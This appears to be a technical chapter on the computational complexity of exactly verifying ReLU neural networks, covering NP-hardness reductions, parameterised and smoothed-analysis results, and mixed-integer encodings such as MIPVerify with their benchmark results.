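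In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, and coNP is defined the same way for "no" answers. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so a proof of NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if they do.

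### Violations have short certificates

The problem is to decide whether some allowed input has a margin of zero or less. Such an input is the obvious certificate for "yes", since running the network on it once confirms the violation. Katz and colleagues used this reasoning in 2017 to argue that the problem is in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out a gap in the argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. A certificate has to be short, but the argument doesn't limit how many digits the input needs.

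The repaired proof uses the activation pattern as the certificate, with one bit for each ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, all constraints are linear, so minimising the margin is a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. If the minimum is zero or less, the solution contains a violating input. The missing limit on the number of digits in that input follows from a standard theorem that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that is not much longer to write down than the program itself.

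The running example has two ReLUs, so it has four activation patterns. When the first neuron is on and the second is off, x ranges over [0, 1]. When the first is off and the second is on, x ranges over [−1, 0]. The other two patterns occur only at x = 0. The linear program for each pattern has a minimum of 1/4, so no pattern allows a violation and the property holds.

Reaching that conclusion took all four programs, whereas one would have been enough to establish a violation. Certifying safety is the coNP side of the problem. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A proof of safety does not have to list them all, because a good lower bound can rule out many at once. But verification is NP-complete, so if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, then for any proof format and any fixed power of the network's size, there are safe networks whose shortest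 proof is longer than that power.

### A network that computes cuts

A *cut* of a graph divides its nodes into two groups, and the size of the cut is the number of edges that run between the groups. Whether a graph has a cut with at least K edges is a classic NP-complete question. A short construction, which appears in Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns it into a question about a ReLU network. Give each node i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let

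```
h(x) = sum over edges {i, j} of   ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)
     = sum over edges {i, j} of   |xᵢ − xⱼ|
```

The maximum of h over the unit cube equals the size of the largest cut.

The proof starts with the corners of the cube, where every coordinate is 0 or 1. Each corner splits the nodes into two groups, those with value 0 and those with value 1. An edge contributes 1 to h if it joins the two groups and 0 if it does not, so h is the size of this cut. Every cut corresponds to a corner, so the maximum of h is at least the size of the largest cut.

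It remains to show that h is no larger anywhere else in the cube than at the best corner. For any x in the cube, if every coordinate except x₁ is held fixed, h is a sum of terms |x₁ − xⱼ| and a constant, so it is convex in x₁. A convex function on an interval has its maximum at an endpoint, so moving x₁ to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger value, does not lower h. Repeating this for the other coordinates leads to a corner where h is at least as large as it was at x. Hence h(x) is at most the size of some cut.

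On a triangle, a corner with three equal coordinates gives 0. Every other corner separates one node from the other two and gives 2, so the maximum should be 2. One can check this directly, because the pairwise distances between three numbers add up to twice the distance between the largest and the smallest. The point (0, 1/2, 1) is not a corner but also gives 2, and moving its middle coordinate to 0 or 1 leaves the value unchanged.

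Suppose the property to verify is h(x) < K, with margin K − h(x). The minimum margin is K minus the size of the largest cut, so the property fails exactly when the graph has a cut with at least K edges. For the triangle, the property holds at K = 3 with a minimum margin of 1, and fails at K = 2. A polynomial-time exact verifier could be used to decide whether any graph has a cut with at least K edges, so finding a violation is NP-hard, even for a network with a single hidden layer, one output and two ReLUs per edge. Moving one coordinate at a time proves that some corner is optimal, but not which of the 2ⁿ corners it is.

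Minimising h, by contrast, is trivial, because h is never negative and is zero whenever all inputs are equal. The two problems share the same network but differ in the sign of the objective. Minimising the margin K − h pushes every activation up, against the non-convex side of its constraint.

### From 3-SAT to one hidden layer

The original hardness proof by Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". Encoding a clause with ReLUs is easy if each input is exactly 0 or 1. But network inputs vary continuously, and an input of 0.4 might satisfy the encoded constraints without corresponding to any assignment.

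Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values with a small extra network for each variable, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), whose output had to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass this test, but Sälzer and Lange showed that every input between 0 and 1 does. For example, when ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, both terms are zero. Their replacement is ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only at 0 and 1. The original theorem is still correct, and a later, extended version of the Reluplex paper also repairs this part of the proof, though according to Sälzer and Lange not the argument about certificates.

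Sälzer and Lange then reduced the network to one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, its output is

```
y = sum over variables of  |xᵢ − 1/2|   −   sum over clauses of  ReLU(1 − s)
```

where s adds up the three literals of the clause, counting xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. On the unit cube the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts 1 for each clause that such an assignment leaves unsatisfied. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

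The problem also remains NP-hard under other restrictions on the network. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved it for deep networks with at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

Exact verification remains hard even when the input set is small or simple. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that certifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for *every* input set that contains a ball, however small, and for every threshold on the output. The paper describes the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, although Sälzer and Lange's theorem already covers it when the inputs form a box.

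The proof uses the cut function of a graph whose edge weights may be negative. The network's output is positive for some input exactly when some cut has a positive total weight. To see why, pick a level t and put all nodes with xᵢ > t in one group. The distance |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the length of the range of t that separates i from j, so the output is the integral over t of the weights of these cuts. If no cut has a positive weight, the output cannot be positive. The network has no biases, so halving the input halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Suitable biases can move the origin to the centre of any given ball, so verification stays hard in the worst case however small the perturbation ε in a robustness property.

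### Approximate answers

A proof needs only a lower bound on the margin, so an approximate minimum could be enough. For the unweighted cut function, a rough approximation is easy to get. Assigning each node to one of two groups at random cuts each edge with probability 1/2, so the largest cut contains at least half of the edges. Half the number of edges therefore estimates the size of the largest cut to within a factor of two.

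This guarantee fails when negative weights are allowed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The weighted cut function shows why, because its maximum over the unit cube is positive if some cut has positive weight and zero otherwise. An approximation within any factor must also be positive in the first case and zero in the second, so it would decide whether a positive-weight cut exists, which is NP-hard.

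Approximating a ReLU network's maximum can remain NP-hard even when the allowed additive error grows with the network. Soltanalian encodes a formula with m clauses in a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose maximum is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied. A theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The maxima in these two cases differ by at least m/30, so estimating the maximum with an error below m/60 would distinguish them and is therefore NP-hard.

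This limits the relaxations in later sections. Unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time relaxation gives a lower bound below the true minimum on some networks, and on some of these the gap is large enough to leave a true property undecided.

### Few unstable neurons, few inputs

All the hard instances above have many unstable neurons and many inputs, and the problem becomes easier when either number is small. If the pre-activation bounds leave k neurons unstable, there are at most 2ᵏ activation patterns to check, each with one linear program. Ten unstable neurons therefore require at most 1,024 programs, however many neurons the network has. Sälzer and Lange similarly note that networks with a bounded number of ReLUs can be verified in polynomial time.

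With few inputs, most patterns never occur. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs, each neuron switches along a hyperplane in the input space (a point on a line, a line in a plane, and so on). The n hyperplanes divide the space into at most

```
C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)
```

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k out of n. For fixed d, this grows like nᵈ instead of 2ⁿ. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, turned this count into a verifier that visits every region and solves linear programs there. Its running time is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the number of inputs. They proved a similar result for a second design, the two-level lattice network, which can represent any function that a ReLU network computes. But they caution that a lattice network may need far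 more neurons than an ordinary deep network to represent the same function, so being polynomial in its size can be a weak guarantee.

The same argument applies to each layer of a deeper network. Within each region left by the earlier layers, the next layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the input, so its n neurons cut the region into at most about nᵈ pieces. Froese and colleagues include the output layer in the layer count ℓ, so there are ℓ − 1 hidden layers and enumeration takes time n^((ℓ−1)d), multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The table compares the number of patterns with the maximum number of regions, counted with the sum above for each hidden layer.

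| Network | Inputs | Activation patterns | Regions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (2 ReLUs) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| One hidden layer of 300 ReLUs | 5 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| ACAS Xu (six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs) | 5 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

(The running example has only two regions, since both of its neurons switch at x = 0.) The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, but they are too deep for plain enumeration. Practical solvers succeed on them because they rule out most cases without examining them individually.

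### Can anything beat enumeration?

In the bound n^((ℓ−1)d), the number of inputs, d, appears in the exponent of n. An algorithm that took, say, 2ᵈ · n steps would be much faster. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, it would take about a million steps, compared with 10³⁰ for nᵈ. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · Nᶜ, where N is the length of the problem's description, f may be any function, and the exponent c does not depend on d. Checking 2ᵏ patterns is such an algorithm, with the number of unstable neurons, k, as the parameter.

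The W-hierarchy is the standard tool for showing that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. It is a sequence of problem classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before, and W[1] contains all the fixed-parameter tractable problems. The typical hard problem for W[1] is finding a clique, a set of k nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. In a graph with n nodes, trying every set of k takes about nᵏ steps, and no known algorithm keeps k out of the exponent of n. The higher levels are defined by asking whether a logic circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k ones. The level is the largest number of gates with three or more inputs on any path through the circuit.

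Froese and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network ever has a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer, and each further layer raises the level by one. This makes it unlikely that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d, even for one hidden layer.

The cut construction could not have shown this, because it uses one input for every node of the graph, and a proof about d has to keep d small. Their reduction for one hidden layer starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours and looks for a clique with one node of each colour, using only k inputs. Each node receives a different whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. For each node of colour c, the network has a narrow spike of height 1 in input x_c at that node's number. For each edge between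 colours r and l, it has another spike in x_r + x_l at the sum of the two nodes' numbers. Each spike takes three ReLUs. Suppose the first colour has nodes 1 and 2, the second has nodes 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 4. At the input (2, 4), both node spikes and the edge spike at 6 contribute 1, so the output is 3. At (1, 4), the sum is 5, which matches no edge, so the output is 2. With k colours, the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it does not.

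A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, gives a matching lower bound on the running time. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n, such as √n or n/log n. Froese and colleagues show that if the hypothesis is true, then for any fixed number of layers no algorithm decides positivity in time f(d) · N^o(d), and for a fixed number of inputs none does in time f(ℓ) · N^o(ℓ), whatever the function f. The exponent must therefore grow at least in proportion to d, and also to ℓ, as it does in n^((ℓ−1)d). They conclude that plain enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case.

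Exact verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. The digits of a long input number can encode many choices, which the early layers extract one at a time.

The same work shows that convexity can be hard to detect. The margin of the running example is constant, although its formula does not make this obvious. For one hidden layer, a polynomial-time test can detect convexity. The test groups the neurons that switch on the same hyperplane and adds up their bends, and the function is convex if the total is non-negative on every hyperplane. In the running example, both neurons switch at x = 0, where ReLU(x) raises the slope by 1 and −ReLU(−x) lowers it by 1, so the bends cancel. With two or more hidden layers, deciding whether a network computes a convex function is W[1]-hard or worse in the number of inputs. We therefore cannot expect a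 verifier to determine in general whether a deep network's margin is convex.

### Random noise on the weights

All these results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks with carefully chosen weights. The hardness may depend on exact coincidences between weights that never occur in practice. The simplex method for linear programming is a precedent. It takes exponential time on certain contrived problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that its expected running time becomes polynomial once a little random noise is added to any problem. This kind of study, in which an adversary picks the problem and random noise is then added, is called smoothed analysis.

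Soltanalian applied smoothed analysis to exact verification. An adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the result is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the output threshold are unchanged. The theorem states that no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of digits and 1/σ for every network the adversary might choose, unless NP lies in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3, and few researchers believe that it contains NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per neuron, with σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

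The proof relies on the gap between formulas that can be fully satisfied and those for which every assignment leaves a tenth of the m clauses unsatisfied. With the threshold halfway between the two possible maxima, the noise would have to shift the output by at least m/60, or about 0.017m, to change the answer. The expected shift is at most about 0.009m, and the probability that the answer changes is at most e^(−m/8), which shrinks as the network grows. Verifying the noisy network therefore almost always shows whether the formula can be fully satisfied.

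This argument works only if the gap grows with the network. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of a small block of 32 ReLUs and measured how much noise could be added before a sufficient condition for an unchanged answer failed. When every block contributed to the gap, the tolerable noise fell only from 0.00115 for one block to 0.00113 for 128, but it fell to 0.0000085 when only one block contributed. Many simpler hardness proofs would fail under a fixed amount of noise because a single unsatisfied clause decides the answer.

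The theorem shows that exact coincidences among the weights are not the only reason verification is hard, but it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The adversary still chooses the network, and the noise moves it only slightly, so the perturbed network stays close to one that encodes a formula. Training on data may produce quite different networks, with few unstable neurons or with large margins. Soltanalian lists both as cases where polynomial-time algorithms remain possible, along with networks that have a fixed number of inputs.

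### Smooth activations, uncertain weights and repeated networks

Guessing an activation pattern works because a ReLU has two linear pieces. If the activation function is a polynomial, a violation is instead a solution to a system of polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is called the *existential theory of the reals*. Its complexity class, ∃ℝ, contains NP and is probably larger. Tanh and sigmoid involve exponentials, so exact verification with them goes beyond polynomial systems. Bournez and colleagues note that whether any algorithm exists for such constraints depends on contested hypotheses.

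Allowing a tolerance δ avoids the difficulty. The verifier must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, and must report safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. This version is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common activations, even when no hidden layer has more than six neurons.

Uncertain weights can also raise the complexity of verifying ReLU networks to ∃ℝ. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers faults in the memory that stores a network, so that each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval. Each neuron then multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations, which makes the constraints nonlinear even when the activation pattern is fixed. Deciding whether a violation exists is then ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks with no nonlinear activations.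 The paper also examines the search for backdoors, which asks whether some trigger causes the wrong output on *every* input. When the trigger comes from a finite set of values, this problem is complete for the class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. A polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks therefore cannot solve it unless the hierarchy collapses to below that level.

A controller applies the same network repeatedly, and its safety depends on where the system ends up after many steps. Bournez and colleagues study networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per hidden layer that receive their own output as the next input. They ask whether some starting point in a box reaches a forbidden region within T steps. The problem is NP-complete if running time is measured relative to T itself. If it is measured relative to the number of binary digits of T, so that a million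 steps count as about 20, the problem is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every network. This is because such a network can simulate any computer program, and reaching the forbidden region can represent the program halting.

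## Exact encodings with integer variables

Exact verification is NP-hard, but it can be written as a *mixed-integer linear program*, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving such programs is also NP-hard, but there are good solvers, which developers have improved for decades and businesses use for scheduling and logistics. Each unstable ReLU gets a *binary variable*, which is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on. Everything else in the program is linear, so the non-convexity comes only from these binary variables. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes this formulation as the root of many verification algorithms.

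### The big-M encoding

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation z, activation a and pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. The linear constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z already describe the lower side of a = max(0, z). For the upper side we need a ≤ 0 when the neuron is off and a ≤ z when it is on. The binary variable δ selects which of these two applies:

```
a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ u·δ
a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)
δ in {0, 1}
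```

If δ = 1, the fourth line becomes a ≤ z, which together with the second gives a = z. The first line then requires z ≥ 0, and the third, a ≤ u, holds because z ≤ u. If δ = 0, the first and third lines give a = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth, a ≤ z − l, holds because z ≥ l. The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph with z between l and u.

This is called a big-M encoding because many versions use a single large constant M in place of both u and −l. Each constant must be large enough that its constraint has no effect when it is not needed. If a constant is too small, the encoding can exclude valid inputs. For example, the margin x + 2 − 4 ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], used earlier, is negative at x = 1. If we wrongly set u = 1/2, a neuron that is on must satisfy x = a ≤ 1/2, so all inputs above 1/2 become infeasible. The smallest remaining margin is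 1/2, so the verifier reports a false property as proved.

Solvers usually start by relaxing the program so that δ can take any value between 0 and 1. To find out what this allows, we can eliminate δ. The third line requires δ ≥ a/u, and the fourth requires δ ≤ 1 − (a − z)/(−l). Since a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, the lower limit is at least 0 and the upper limit is at most 1. A suitable δ therefore exists exactly when

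```
a/u ≤ 1 − (a − z)/(−l),     or equivalently     a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
```

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the straight line between the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this inequality bounds a triangle, the smallest convex set containing the graph. Dropping the whole-number requirement therefore gives exactly the *triangle relaxation*, whose geometry is the subject of the next section.

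### The running example with good and bad bounds

Both neurons of the running example have pre-activations between −1 and 1, so the encoding is

```
minimise     a₁ − a₂ − x + 1/4
subject to   −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
             a₁ ≥ 0,   a₁ ≥  x,   a₁ ≤ δ₁,   a₁ ≤  x + 1 − δ₁
             a₂ ≥ 0,   a₂ ≥ −x,   a₂ ≤ δ₂,   a₂ ≤ −x + 1 − δ₂
             δ₁, δ₂ in {0, 1}
```

With δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0, the constraints give x ≥ 0, a₁ = x and a₂ = 0, so the objective is 1/4. With δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 1, they give x ≤ 0, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = −x, and the objective is again 1/4. The other two settings allow only x = 0, where the objective is also 1/4, so the minimum is exactly 1/4.

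If δ₁ and δ₂ may be fractions, the upper side of the second triangle is a₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. The smallest objective for a given x is then

```
max(0, x) − (1 − x)/2 − x + 1/4  =  |x|/2 − 1/4
```

and the minimum is −1/4, at x = 0. There δ₂ = 1/2, and the second neuron outputs 1/2 when it should output 0.

Suppose the verifier uses the loose bounds −10 and 10 for both neurons. These bounds are valid, so the integer program still has a minimum of 1/4. But the upper side of the triangle is now a₂ ≤ (10 − x)/2, which allows a₂ = 5 at x = 0 even though the real neuron never outputs more than 1. The relaxed minimum falls to −4.75. In general, bounds of −M and M give a relaxed minimum of 1/4 − M/2.

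Loose bounds therefore slow the solver down but do not make its answer wrong. The solver fixes binary variables one by one and solves a relaxation after each choice. As soon as a relaxation has a positive minimum, the solver can skip every setting of the remaining variables. With a weak relaxation this happens late or not at all, and in the worst case the solver must try all 2ᵏ settings for k unstable neurons.

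### NSVerify, MIPVerify and ILP

NSVerify, one of three primal methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, comes from Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. It uses one constant M for the whole network. It adds the forbidden outputs as a constraint and checks whether the program has any solution, rather than minimising a margin. Lomuscio and Maganti proved that a solution exists exactly when some allowed input produces a forbidden output. The method is therefore exact, provided M is at least as large as the absolute value of every pre-activation bound. Its relaxation is loose, however, because an M large enough for the neuron with the widest range is larger than most of the others need.

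The main example was a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, with three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. The network met three of its four requirements. For the fourth, the solver took less than a second to find a state in which the network pushed the cart in the wrong direction. The running time depended on more than the number of binary variables. Two problems about a swinging robot arm, with 173 and 192 binary variables, took 3.3 and 47.3 seconds, while a text classifier with 526 took 40.3 seconds.

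An encoding that is exact on paper can still give wrong answers because of the solver's arithmetic. Lomuscio and Maganti allowed each neuron's equations to be slightly off, with a limit on the total error, because rounding could otherwise make a reachable output look unreachable. A very large M can cause the opposite error, because solvers accept values for binary variables that are only approximately 0 or 1. If δ = 0.00001 counts as 0 and M is 100,000, the constraint a ≤ Mδ allows an output of 1 from a neuron that should output 0. The solver may then report a false counterexample, though running the real network on that input would show the error.

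Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake presented MIPVerify in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). It uses separate bounds l and u for each neuron, as in the encoding above, and needs no binary variables for stable neurons. It can check robustness within a fixed perturbation limit or find the smallest distance from the original image to a misclassified one. The classifier is robust to every perturbation smaller than this distance. MIPVerify is as exact as NSVerify but takes time to compute bounds before the search begins.

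It also encodes the maximum of several numbers, using one binary variable for each candidate and requiring exactly one of these variables to equal 1. A single program can therefore cover all the rival classes. The encoding can omit any candidate whose upper bound is no higher than another candidate's lower bound.

Iterative linear programming (ILP) avoids binary variables. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues fix the activation pattern that the network has on the original image. This makes the network affine, so a linear program can find the nearest misclassified image with the same pattern. The answer is exact for that linear region, but the search excludes all the others. To save time, the search also covers only one rival class, the one with the second-highest score. Bastani and colleagues call limiting the search to one region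 a convex restriction, the opposite of a relaxation. A smaller feasible set cannot lower the minimum, so ILP gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified image.

For example, suppose the margin is x + 2 − 4 ReLU(x) and the original input is x = −1/2, where the neuron is off. In the region where it stays off, the margin is x + 2, which first reaches zero at x = −2, 1.5 away from the input. But the margin also reaches zero at x = 2/3, where the neuron is on, and that is only about 1.17 away. Liu and colleagues describe all the methods in their survey as sound, but their version of ILP reports that the property holds if the violation it finds lies outside the input set. If the input set is every x within 1.3 of −1/2, it would report that the property holds, even though the set includes x = 0.8, where the margin is −0.4. ILP is therefore useful for finding counterexamples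 but cannot prove safety.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, the program found misclassified images within 20 of the 255 brightness levels for 7.15% of the test images, compared with 1.32% for an earlier search method. It solved each problem iteratively. It first ignored the inequalities that keep the solution inside the region, then added only those that the solution violated and solved again. This took about 1.5 seconds per image, whereas including all the inequalities from the start took more than two minutes.

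### How MIPVerify gets its bounds

The fastest way to bound a neuron is *interval arithmetic*, which computes the neuron's range from the ranges of its inputs as if those inputs could vary independently. The bounds are exact for the first layer when X is a box, but usually loose for later layers. In the running example, a₁ and a₂ lie between 0 and 1 and x between −1 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 − 1 + 1/4 = −1.75 on the margin. This calculation does not use the fact that a₂ can be 1 only when x is −1. A slower method solves two linear programs for each neuron to minimise and maximise its pre-activation over a relaxation of the earlier layers.

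Tjeng and colleagues' progressive bounds tightening starts with interval arithmetic and uses linear programs only for neurons that might still be unstable. Once a neuron is known to be stable, tighter bounds would not improve its encoding, which is already a = z or a = 0.

They removed one technique at a time to measure its effect. The test network was a convolutional classifier with 4,804 ReLUs for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search node is a point in the solver's search where it solves a linear program.

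| Version of MIPVerify | Mean time per image | Mean search nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.52 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.77 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds valid for all possible images, not just those in X | 57.96 s | 650 |
| Bounds −M and M, with M the larger of −l and u | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

(The third version also needed about an hour at the start to compute its bounds, which it could then reuse for every image.)

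The last version is over a thousand times slower, even though it still has a separate M for each neuron. Its bounds can make the relaxation much looser. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 2, the top of the triangle, at z = 0, is 0.1 · 2/2.1, or about 0.095. With bounds of −2 and 2, it is 1, more than ten times as high. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds, presumably because the linear programs for later layers include the looser constraints from earlier ones.

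### What MIPVerify could verify

On small MNIST networks, MIPVerify found the exact distance to the nearest misclassified image 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the hardware may have differed, but this is unlikely to explain such a large ratio. When distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel, the best lower bound from faster, incomplete methods was less than half the exact distance.

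For the network with 4,804 ReLUs, they determined whether each of the 10,000 test images was robust, which took about ten hours on eight processor cores. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, 4.38% of the images were misclassified or could be made so, and the rest were provably robust. An attack had previously found 4.11%, and an incomplete verifier had put the figure at no more than 5.82%. They also tested a separate network with the same architecture, whose training was meant to make it robust to changes of up to 0.4. It misclassified 26.13% of the unaltered images. With changes of up to 0.4, the exact figure rose to 48.98%, but the attack found only 39.22%, which shows that even a strong attack can miss many counterexamples.

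The largest network tested had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The solver reached its limit of 1,200 seconds on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of the images even without perturbation, so the result is stronger evidence that the solver can handle networks of this size than that it can verify useful image classifiers.

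The total number of ReLUs was a poor guide to running time. The table gives averages per image for five MNIST networks, again with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1.

| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| Small convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
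| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Two layers of 200, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, trained with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The slower one had more unstable neurons, and the verifier could rule out an average of only 3.1 rival classes in advance, compared with 6.6 for the faster one. Training can therefore make a network much easier to verify without making it smaller.

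These times are also far better than the worst case. With 121 unstable neurons, there are about 3 × 10³⁶ settings of the binary variables, yet the solver needed fewer than two search nodes on average. The initial relaxation was enough, or nearly enough, for most images, but this is not guaranteed.

### Fewer binary variables

The worst case depends on the number of binary variables, so removing unnecessary ones helps. In the running example, δ₁ is unnecessary. Minimisation pushes a₁ down, so the constraints a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ x are enough, and δ₁ can be removed along with both constraints containing it. The program with δ₂ as its only binary variable still has a minimum of exactly 1/4.

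Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, generalise this into an encoding they call the sign-absolute reformulation. They write ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2 and group the neurons of the last hidden layer by the signs of their weights in the objective. If the weight is positive, they write z = v − w, with v and w at least zero, and replace |z| by v + w. Minimisation makes v or w zero, so v + w equals |z| without a binary variable. Only unstable neurons with negative weights still need a binary variable.

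The signs swap between the problems of finding a lower and an upper bound on an output, so each unstable neuron in the last hidden layer needs a binary variable in only one of them. This halves the layer's total across the two problems. Xu and colleagues state that nobody can reduce the number of binary variables for earlier layers without losing exactness, unless P equals NP. This can only be a claim about networks in general, because minimising the output of an input-convex network, for example, requires no binary variables in any layer.

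The paper compares the new encoding with a standard one on ten small classifiers, using 100 images for each and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The new encoding settled between one and six more images per network. Among the images that did not time out, the average time was 10% to 34% lower. On seven hard problems with a longer limit, it was 1.3 to 2.6 times as fast. But both encodings, as the paper defines them, use the larger of |l| and |u| as a single constant M for each neuron, the choice that slowed MIPVerify down so much, so the comparison does not show how much time the new encoding would save with separate bounds.

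Xu and colleagues also built a verifier, LayerABS, that extends the saving to earlier layers. When it computes bounds for the neurons in a layer, it treats that layer as the network's output, so the layer before it becomes the last hidden layer. LayerABS first tries a linear relaxation of the whole network. If that fails, it encodes only the last two layers exactly, and if that also fails, it encodes the whole network exactly.

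On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, MIPVerify settled 53 of 100 images and LayerABS settled 75. LayerABS settled 74 with the standard encoding, so most of the improvement comes from its staged approach. On the other five networks in this test, the new encoding added at most two images. Without the stages, the new encoding settled only 22 images on the nine-layer network and timed out on the other 78. That network has only 1,800 ReLUs, far fewer than the largest networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, so exact encodings can still fail on small networks.

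### Keeping the network out of the integer program

Some planning problems have integer decisions of their own and use a network to predict the consequences. Encoding the network adds many variables to a problem that may already be hard. Zeng and colleagues give an example with 500 water samples and a network with 64 layers of 512 neurons. The encoding increased the problem from 500 variables to 5.9 million, with 7.8 million constraints, and the solver had not finished after two hours.

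Their alternative, *dual decomposition*, makes a continuous copy u of the integer decisions x. The network f sees only u, and the integer solver handles only x. The requirement u = x moves into the objective:

```
cᵀx + dᵀf(u) + λᵀ(u − x) + (ρ/2)·‖u − x‖²
```

Here c and d are the objective coefficients of the decisions and of the network's outputs. The multipliers λ weight the difference between u and x, and the last term penalises large differences. In each round, an integer solver chooses the best x for the current u, gradient steps improve u for that x, and then the method adds ρ(u − x) to λ. It stops when u and x agree. The number of integer variables does not depend on the network's size, and the computation per round grows only in proportion to that size.

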